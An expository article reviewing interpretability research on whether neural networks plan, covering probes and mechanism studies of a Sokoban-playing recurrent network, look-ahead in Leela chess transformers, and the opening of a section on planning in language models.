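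A network is searching, rather than settling, if it compares alternatives, and whether it does so may be the hardest question to answer. Activity for two routes at once could be part of a comparison, but it could also appear while one plan is replacing another, or when stored responses favour both moves. Separate values for the routes, with a choice that depends on them, would be stronger evidence of search, though a search over constraints might not produce such values.

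Changing the goal can also help distinguish search from stored responses, but neither result is conclusive. A system that reaches the new goal could still be using stored responses, since the 56-entry table works for any goal in the ring. Failure would not rule out search either, because a programmer could write a breadth-first search that looks only for G. The test is most informative when training could not have supplied the answers for the new goal.

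The remaining question is whether the process extends to new cases. No table could cover every arrangement of walls on a ten-by-ten grid, so an agent that reaches the goal in many unfamiliar mazes must be using something more general than a table. It could still be following a simple rule, such as keeping one hand on the wall, which solves many mazes without a map or a plan, though often by a long route. Consistently finding the shortest route in new mazes would be much better evidence of planning.

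## Sokoban: a network that builds and revises a plan

Sokoban is a maze puzzle in which a wrong push can make the level impossible to finish. The player walks around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, and the player cannot pull it back. A box in a corner is stuck because the player cannot get behind it. A box against an outer wall can only slide along that wall, so if there is no target along it, the player has lost. Pushing a box onto a target can also be a mistake if it blocks the way for the others. Deciding whether an arbitrary level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

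### A network that plays better when it waits

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan from reward alone if nothing in its design resembled a planning routine. They trained it on 900,000 computer-generated levels and gave it ten points for finishing a level, plus smaller rewards for placing boxes.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the values on that square and its eight neighbours using kernels, which are small tables of weights that are the same for every square. A tick is one run through all three layers, and the network runs three ticks before each move. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer on the next tick.

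After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 percent of levels it had not trained on. A large network without recurrence solved 96 percent, and networks designed to copy the structure of a planning algorithm solved between 56 and 84 percent. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by this kind of behaviour, regardless of mechanism. They also expected a planner to do better with more time to think. To test this, they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept updating its memory. Its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 percent.

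Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained a network of the same design in 2024, measured a gain of 4.7 percent from six extra steps. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. When the network failed a level that it could solve with the extra steps, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The gain counts against the view that the network only looks up moves, but it is consistent with both search and settling. The benefit of extra steps did not correspond to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined on the same levels. This suggests that the network works differently from A*.

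The network also learned to gain time by walking in circles. On some levels it returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five moves. When they made the network stand still for the first six steps, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60 percent of levels, the network then made the same moves as in the original run for at least 30 steps. When they trained new networks with waiting penalized less than moving, waiting replaced much of the circling. A few cycles may be accidents, but most seem to give the network more computation before a push it cannot undo.

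### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan inside a network of this design. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, so they trained linear probes to read two things about each square: from which direction, if any, the player would step onto it again, and in which direction, if any, a box would leave it. The possible answers to each were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on the network's later moves, so the researchers labeled the squares after it had finished each level.

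Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer held for a single square. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board itself. The probes trained on the network's memory did far better at all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input greatly improved the probes trained on the board but barely improved those trained on the memory. The network had therefore already gathered the relevant information at each square.

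Taufeeque and colleagues obtained similar results on hard levels. Their probes had F1 scores of 86 out of 100 for box movements and 72 for the player's movements. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of actual moves it predicts. The box probe predicted at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

The probes' outputs, when drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes change as the network runs. In one level, the plan first had a box following an obvious route that could not work, then changed to a longer one. In another, the plan switched a box to a different target. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Bush and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but they also measured the improvement across 1,000 levels. They kept the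 network from moving for five steps, or 15 ticks, and during that time the decoded plan matched its later moves steadily better. Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans also improved during the circling, by 0.96 points of F1 per step compared with 0.60 at matching moments outside a cycle.

A network of this kind also seems able to continue a plan from one move to the next instead of starting afresh each time. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained new Sokoban networks that run through their layers only once per move, and read their plans with the same kind of probe. A four-layer network began with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two played almost equally well. This comparison covers only two networks.

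To find out whether the network uses its plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. For each answer *k*, a probe has a direction *w<sub>k</sub>* in the space of possible activity. Adding this direction to the memory *g<sub>x,y</sub>* at a square,

*g′<sub>x,y</sub>* = *g<sub>x,y</sub>* + *w<sub>k</sub>*,

should make the network act as though *k* were its plan for that square. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one.

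The player then took the long way round in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer edited. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 28 to 34 percent. When the two routes were for a box, the edits worked in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random directions. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, including on squares they had not edited.

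The researchers designed these simple levels themselves, 25 of each kind, each in eight rotations and reflections. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit that sets the probe's reading at a square to a chosen value. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the push as intended 49 percent of the time. In many of the failures, the intended push would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. For the player's direction, the corresponding figures were only 7 and 21 percent. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes and to work out the player's route from that. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

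Bush and colleagues also examined when the plans appear in training by saving a copy of the network every million training steps, up to 50 million. The copies whose plans probes could read well also solved more levels when given five extra steps to think. This correlation would be weak evidence by itself, because many abilities improve together early in training, but together with the edits it supports the idea that the network uses the extra time to improve its plan.

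AI agents have since repeated part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of agents a trained network and asked them whether it forms plans, without providing the original paper or web access. The agents, built on several language models, worked in a research environment called Station, where they chose their own experiments and read each other's results. Du and Chung divided Bush and colleagues' findings into 11 parts, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 across three runs. They did best on the probing results and did not discover that routes grow from both ends. Chung co-wrote the original paper, and the language models may have encountered it in training. But other AI research systems using the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

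### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network makes its plan. They could read the plan directly from the network's channels, without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the network will push a box right from that square. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Twenty of these represent box movements, ten represent the player's movements and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight hold the next move, eight mainly mark targets and 21 have no clear meaning.

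Suppose a box stands in an open row with its target four squares to the right. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate the "box right" channel near the box and, separately, just before the target. Other kernels extend these two pieces of the route by passing activity one square at a time, forward to where a push would take the box and backward to where the box would have come from. After an update or two the pieces meet, and the channel contains the whole route. The forward and backward kernels encode how each kind of push changes a box's position.

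A separate set of kernels lets a path turn corners by passing activity from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. These connections are weaker than the ones that continue straight, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it. Walls, boxes and targets add negative values that stop a path from running into them or past them.

The negative values also erase paths that lead nowhere. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backward from the target went straight through a junction, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. The negative value at the second wall then spread back along the path, through the same kind of kernel that extends paths, and weakened it all the way to the junction. The other branch could then grow until it joined the path coming from the box.

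To check this explanation, the researchers made the values at the second wall positive. The dead end stayed in the plan, and the network planned a route through the wall. They then made the same change in cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. The change kept the plan from fading 85 percent of the time in channels for distant moves and 49 percent of the time in channels for moves within about ten steps, perhaps because negative values in the channels for nearer moves have other uses too.

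One of those uses is competition between directions. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on every square, so a slightly stronger direction gains strength until the others switch off. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two moves one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

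This competition would cause a problem if two boxes had to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. Separate long-term channels solve it by holding the later push, outside the competition, until the earlier one is over.

The network derives the player's route from its plan for the boxes. It copies each planned push into a channel for the player's movements, shifted by one square because the player must stand behind the box. The channels for the player's movements also extend a path from the player to the box. Four other channels pick out the next move, and another four spread it across the board for the network's final layers to read. After the player moves, the new picture of the board removes that step from the plan.

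Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extending kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, and most of these networks showed the same pattern of competition. In the main network, the competition developed within the first 19 million of two billion training steps.

### Tests of the mechanism

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly reset chosen channels so that those channels could still respond to the board but could not carry a plan forward. Resetting all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while resetting the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Part of this difference could come from the larger number of path channels, so they also reset random sets of 37 path channels. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent, about four times as much as resetting the 37 other channels.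 The network still solved some levels without any path memory, presumably because it can rebuild a short plan before each move.

They also edited channels to make the player take a different action from the one the network had chosen, using 10,000 moments from play.

| What they edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
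| Channels that pick out the next move | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Box movements, using the earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Player movements, using the earlier probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because changing a channel that holds the next move should change the move. The score for box path channels is better evidence, since these channels represent routes. The player path channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included moments when the player was pushing one. The probes did worse than the channels because they also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan.

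Taufeeque and colleagues put their explanation to a stronger test by using it to repair a failure. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on a 40-by-40 level its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. They reasoned that the kernels were too weak for such distances. They multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by a constant, without retraining, and the network solved the level. They give the constant as 1.4 in the main text, but in the appendix they report success with 1.2 and show the plan getting stuck in a loop with 1.4.

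### Settling or search?

Bush and colleagues compare the algorithm to a bidirectional search that extends many paths in parallel, and Taufeeque and colleagues also describe it as searching from both ends. Several features of the network strongly support this comparison. It builds partial routes, can keep two alternatives active at once, and abandons routes that hit walls to try another branch. Its kernels act as a partial model of the game, and the strength of activity along a route acts somewhat like a score. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no simultaneous plans and no mechanism for choosing between them, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. Their later discovery of competing routes weakens that conclusion.

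But a settling network could have all these features too. In the Sokoban network, the activity at each square changes mainly in response to neighbouring squares. Steps that fit together support each other, steps that conflict inhibit each other, and walls and targets act as constraints. No one has found a list of routes that the network works through one by one. Taufeeque and colleagues use "backtracking" to mean a loss of activity along a path, whereas a conventional search backtracks by returning to a saved position. The spacetime attractor also spreads activity from both ends and lets routes compete, but it has a separate population for each future step. The Sokoban network mostly records the direction of the next push from each square, with only a rough division between sooner and later.

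An experiment with two unfinished routes helps decide between these readings. Taufeeque and colleagues placed both routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left before it reached the target. Both routes reached the target, but activity on the longer one was stronger when it arrived, and the network chose it. When the long route had three squares left to fill and the short one had two, the network chose the short one. A search that compared the lengths of complete routes would have picked the short one both times. The network normally prefers short routes because they are completed sooner. Training penalized it for every step, but the values that decide between routes do not seem to include that penalty.

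The network therefore meets only part of the definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues set out in 2024. It generates several partial plans and selects one. It also tests whether a route is possible, which is a kind of evaluation. But it seems to choose between possible routes by how quickly and strongly they connect, without separately estimating how well each would turn out. Settling is a better description than search of the parts that researchers understand, though a programmer would probably use a search to do the same job. Taufeeque and colleagues also call the network a mesa-optimizer, a further claim about its objective.

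Even "settling" is only loosely accurate, because these studies do not show that the network's activity comes to rest. Hopfield's proof that energy never rises does not apply here, since the network updates all the squares in a layer at once. The network's solve rate also fell slightly when Taufeeque and colleagues gave it more than 16 thinking steps, so it may not always keep a good plan.

The network's failures on large boards also fit a process that builds a path by spreading activity. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on zigzag corridors, which are long but require no difficult choices. It solved them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, no matter how long it ran. Strengthening the weights raised the limit to 25 by 25. A breadth-first search would have continued until it ran out of time or memory, and stored responses would not have needed a stronger signal to cover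 more distance.

Stored preferences still influence the result. The network favours straight paths over turns, and in the level with two equally good routes, a slight bias in its weights broke the tie. Explicit search still solves more levels when it has plenty of time. On the hardest levels that Guez and colleagues tried, a larger version of their network solved 80 percent in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

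The backward paths start wherever the picture shows a target, so the network can work toward targets anywhere on the board and is retargetable in a limited way. These studies did not test whether it could pursue a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from the targets. That would probably require changing the kernels, because they lead the network to push boxes toward targets.

### What the known mechanism leaves out

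The mechanism best explains how the network gets one box around walls to one target. But much of Sokoban's difficulty is deciding which box should go to which target, and in what order. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how it decides when to switch. They also found that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan wins for no apparent reason. If the network compares whole plans anywhere, it may do so in these unexplained choices, so the case for settling is weakest on levels where the order of pushes matters most.

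The labels for the channels are also approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel's activity from the current board and the network's future moves. The reconstructions correlated with the real activity at 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for channels that combine directions. When the researchers used the current board alone, the correlation was below 0.2 for every channel. Future moves therefore account for much of the channels' activity, but a list of those moves does not capture everything. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their method could not represent rejected plans or gradual changes in strength.

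Other networks may plan differently. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a recurrent network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but the detailed account of kernels and channels covers only the recurrent Sokoban network. That network can easily extend a path one square at a time because its memory is laid out like the board and its kernels connect neighbouring squares.

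## Chess: look-ahead in a single forward pass

Most chess transformers have no loop like the one in the Sokoban network, so any look-ahead has to happen in a single forward pass. It also has to account for an opponent's replies.

### Learning from a search and playing without it

Leela Chess Zero normally plays with a tree search, but its network can also choose moves alone. The network gets its skill by imitating the search. During training, the program plays against itself, and before each move the search examines hundreds of positions. It visits a move more often if the network recommends that move or gives a high value to the positions that follow. If *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to move *a*, that move's share of the visits is

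*π*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*b*).

Training then adjusts the network's own probabilities *p*(*a*) to make

−Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

as small as possible, which happens when *p* matches *π*. Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 0.1, but the search discovers that it wins and spends 600 of its 800 visits on it. The target is then 0.75, and in similar positions the network will come to recommend the sacrifice before any search begins.

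This is amortisation, which leaves open how the network reaches its answer. It might recognise the kinds of position where a sacrifice works, or it might calculate the moves that would follow.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. They took ten million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. To play, a program has the network score each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, so it makes an explicit comparison, but only of the moves available now.

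The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.3 percent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain its play. The small overlap rules out a table of known positions, but the network could still rely on stored rules of thumb. It was also much weaker than Stockfish, the engine it learned from, with a tournament rating of 2299 against 2711.

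In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-weight network on games that Leela had played with search. They compared it with DeepMind's largest model in one tournament.

| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's largest | Scores every legal move | 2299 | 94.2% |
| Chessformer | Takes the top move from one forward pass | 2374 | 93.5% |
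| Chessformer | Scores the position after every legal move | 2466 | 97.2% |

Search still adds a lot of playing strength. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, an older Leela network reached an Elo rating of 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. Without search, it reached 2418 when it scored the position after each legal move and chose the best, and 2292 when it played the move it recommended most strongly.

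Whether such networks play at grandmaster level is disputed. Ruoss and colleagues first released their work as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They based this description on the network's rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but its rating against other programs there was only 2299. A blog post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned the description, though its author later added that unpublished results from the DeepMind team supported the claimed strength. The revised paper dropped "grandmaster" from its title but kept it in the abstract.

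*Beyond Search-Imitation* still avoids the word. Online ratings are well above face-to-face ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where people use the extra time to calculate but a network limited to one forward pass gains nothing from it.

### Looking for future moves inside the network

An early attempt to find planning inside an AlphaZero-style chess network found none. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the current board from an early layer's activity, then applied it to later layers to see whether it would produce future boards. The method had worked on networks that simulate the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In the chess network, the decoder often produced the current board with pieces added or missing, apparently at random. Occasionally it showed a legal queen move. This is weak evidence against look-ahead, because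 the decoder could only find future positions stored in the same format as the current one.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves instead of future boards in a 15-layer Leela transformer. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, and the 24 attention heads in each layer pass information between squares. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activity on the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

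The researchers needed positions in which a quick impression would not be enough to find the best move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, and also those that the full network failed, since it would not be expected to represent the correct continuation in them. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. All these studies count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

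For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so the difference was likely to involve more than surface features. They then ran the network on the original board while replacing its activity on one square in one layer with activity from the altered board. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct first move.

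In layer 10, replacing the activity on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's square in the middle layers and the first move's square in the late layers. Information about the third move therefore seems to reach the first move partway through the network.

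One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often passes some of that information from the square of the third move to the square of the first, which Jenner and colleagues describe as moving it "backward in time". When they cut this link, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. The researchers found 78 whose links follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the puzzle above, a rook head could pass on what a rook would attack from h4, although no rook is there yet. Blocking these heads from moving information out of the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. Blocking heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

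Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activity. Given the landing square *t* of the first move, it scores every square *y* by

(*U* *h<sub>y</sub>*) · (*V* *h<sub>t</sub>*) + *c*,

where *h* is the activity on a square and training sets *U*, *V* and *c*. After layer 12, the probe chose the correct landing square for the third move in 92 percent of puzzles. The same kind of probe managed 15 percent on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

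The network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, which makes this look-ahead. The results could instead come from stored responses to complex patterns. The network may have learned a pattern in which a knight sacrifice allows a rook to give mate. That pattern would include the mating square, so disturbing the square would disrupt recognition. But the rook, bishop and knight heads are hard to explain as separate memorised combinations because, in many positions, they apply the same knowledge of how pieces move.

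The experiments do not show that the network searches. Jenner and colleagues followed a single best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines. They also kept only about 2.5 percent of their original puzzles. In 83 percent of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47 percent of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. The network may therefore look ahead mainly in sharp positions with forced replies and judge quieter ones by their general features.

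### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined the same network on longer puzzles. Probes predicted the fifth move less well than the third, and the seventh only poorly, though still better than on a network with random weights. Changing the activity on the fifth move's square also affected the network's choice of first move, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. The network therefore looks seven moves ahead only in a weak sense, since this means four moves by the player and three replies, and the signal is faint by the seventh.

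Cruz's evidence for a general mechanism comes from the head in layer 12, which responds most strongly when a player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player's next move lands somewhere else. The head seems to respond to this sequence whether the sequence starts at the first, third or fifth move. Memorising whole combinations would not obviously lead a network to reuse one component this way. But a learned pattern that applies at several points in a sequence could produce the same result, and Cruz admits that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In puzzles where the opponent does not capture on the first square, no single head had a strong effect.

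Failures on longer mates also suggest a limit to how far these networks can look ahead. *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested a newer Leela network on forced checkmates, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate. Solving a mate in five requires a correct first move and then solving a mate in four, so dividing the score at each length by the score for mates one move shorter gives a rough estimate of how often the first move was right.

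| Forced mate in | Whole puzzle solved | Estimated first-move accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The estimate assumes that the shorter mates inside a long puzzle are about as hard as those in the separate tests. Even so, the first move seems to get harder to find as the mate gets longer, as one would expect if the network can look only a few moves ahead. A network that relies on stored responses could show a similar decline in accuracy if long mates vary more and resemble fewer positions in the training games.

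Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. He found 609 puzzles with two good first moves where the network chose each move about half the time. Disturbing the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. So the network's preference for each first move depends partly on the moves that would follow it.

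This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a comparison, but it has a simple alternative explanation. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the others, even if the network does not compare the two lines. The choice would still depend on both continuations, because the move with the higher score gets the higher probability. Under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, this would count as search only if the scores also estimated how well each line turns out, which Cruz did not test.

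Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced whole moves through the newer Leela network. They broke its activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two most probable moves in a position, they picked the 100 features that most influenced that move's probability. The two sets overlapped by 7 percent on average, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.2 percent for random sets. Features also influenced others in the same set much more than those in the other move's set.

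The network therefore processes its top candidate moves largely in parallel. This could be a search that compares moves or a collection of detectors that each favour particular moves. The features that support a move may represent its consequences or only the attacks and defences already on the board.

One of Lin and colleagues' cases shows how the network can go wrong without comparing outcomes. White could give checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and rated a pawn capture higher. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, seemingly unrelated to the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7 percent. Switching off a single feature that registers that pawn had almost the same effect. They traced the low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence. A one-move search would have found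 the checkmate and stopped. The case is unusual, since this network finds 99.9 percent of mates in one.

### Winning moves that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many more failures of this kind in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They switched off all the layers after a chosen point and read the network's move from its normal output. The network's play was rated 993 Elo when cut off after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11 and 2268 with all its layers, so most of the improvement comes in the last few layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied a different network with an adjustable skill setting and found that it relies on attention heads in deeper layers for knight forks as the setting rises.

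The network's ranking of moves also changed from layer to layer and had almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers. The network therefore doesn't seem to settle steadily on one answer, although the early layers may hold information that doesn't yet show up in the ranking.

In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but the full network played a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, using the same difficulty test as Jenner and colleagues. They also required that the network would find the rest of the solution once the first move had been made. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate, and 87 percent had a solution involving a sacrifice. In 68 percent, the network played a quiet move instead.

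Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the middle layers were looking ahead or just favouring aggressive moves and sometimes getting lucky. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify it with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. They also cut the link that carries information back to the first move, in puzzles where look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. The correct move lost first place in 30 percent of these puzzles, which shows that look-ahead was still running and helping that move. It stayed first in the other 70 percent, so other mechanisms must also have supported it.

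The researchers suspected that late layers prefer safe play. They measured this with formulas that an old version of Stockfish used to score features of a position, such as the safety of the king. If *c* is one of these scores and *p*(*m*) is the probability of move *m*, the average change a layer's choices would bring is

Δ*c* = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *p*(*m*) × [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(now)].

Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

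Sandmann and colleagues then calculated which change in the network's activity would reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its move choice, and applied that change at layer 13. With the change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent: it solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes to the activity improved performance far less.

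This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety overrides many winning moves. It is weaker evidence that the intervention recovers answers the network had already computed, because the intervention also solved 34 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Most forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, so a push toward aggressive play would help with some of them even if look-ahead had contributed nothing.

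The training procedure would have favored the correct move over the override. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 percent of its visits went to the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that usually works and may be worth having in ordinary games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* trained a Leela network on puzzles alone, which raised its puzzle score from 93.9 to 96.8 percent but lowered its playing strength by about 258 Elo points. The extra training may have damaged other skills too, but the result shows that solving more puzzles doesn't by itself make a network a better player.

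Even a very small search would have avoided most of these mistakes. Leela's network has a second output that predicts who will win. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, it predicted a better result from the position after the correct move than from the position after the move the network chose. Comparing the positions this way takes a separate forward pass for each one. Within the single pass that chooses the move, the network doesn't reliably select the line with the best predicted outcome, even when it has represented that line.

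### Unfamiliar boards

Boards unlike any in training provide another test of the stored-response view. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-weight transformer to copy Stockfish's preferred moves. They removed every training position in which one side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on the same colour of square. They then tested the network on these kinds of positions and on others it could not have seen.

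| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

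The network almost always made legal moves on unfamiliar boards, although nothing forced it to, so what it had learned about how pieces move also applied there. It chose moves less well on these boards. Part of the drop is harmless, because many moves are about equally good at the start of a game, and 89 percent of its moves from shuffled starting positions were among Stockfish's top ten. On game positions with extra pieces, however, only 43 percent were, compared with 94 percent on ordinary positions. It also played worse than engines that search in full games of Chess960.

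The good results on unusual puzzles fit either account. A short forced sequence works the same way with an extra queen on the board, so both look-ahead and a detector for a familiar tactic around the king should still find it. Stored judgements about what a good position looks like explain the poor results on other unusual positions more easily than look-ahead does. Mészáros and colleagues did not examine the network's internals, so they could not tell whether it had stopped looking ahead on the unfamiliar boards or was looking ahead and misjudging what it found.

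## Language models: choosing a later word before writing toward it

The Sokoban and chess networks learned games that reward looking ahead. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) in human-written text, and each forward pass produces only one token. It is not obvious why such training would produce a plan, or when the model would have time to make one. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) quote a sceptical argument that a system which spends the same time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning. They reply that a line of verse needs only simple planning, and that people plan ahead when they speak even though they are often bad at planning in general.

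Hanna and Ameisen suggest, drawing on earlier research, that next-token training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the training text contains "an accountant" and the model predicts "a", training penalises it for that one token, but then supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict the noun. A model that had to continue from its own mistakes, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning, might be under more pressure to plan.

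Training a model to predict the next word still creates some pressure to anticipate later ones. A writer chooses "an" because of the noun that follows, so a model that can guess the noun will predict the article better. A transformer can also keep that guess available, because its attention heads let each position read the activity at earlier positions. Anything the model computes at the end of one line therefore remains available throughout the next.

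### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to that word or concept.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require "Austin" to influence the choice of "is", which it probably doesn't, because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. Forward planning alone can amount to remembering an answer until it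 is time to give it.

The effect of a goal on the words before it can be written as planning as inference:

*p*(next word | text so far, goal) ∝ *p*(next word | text so far) × *p*(goal | text so far, next word)

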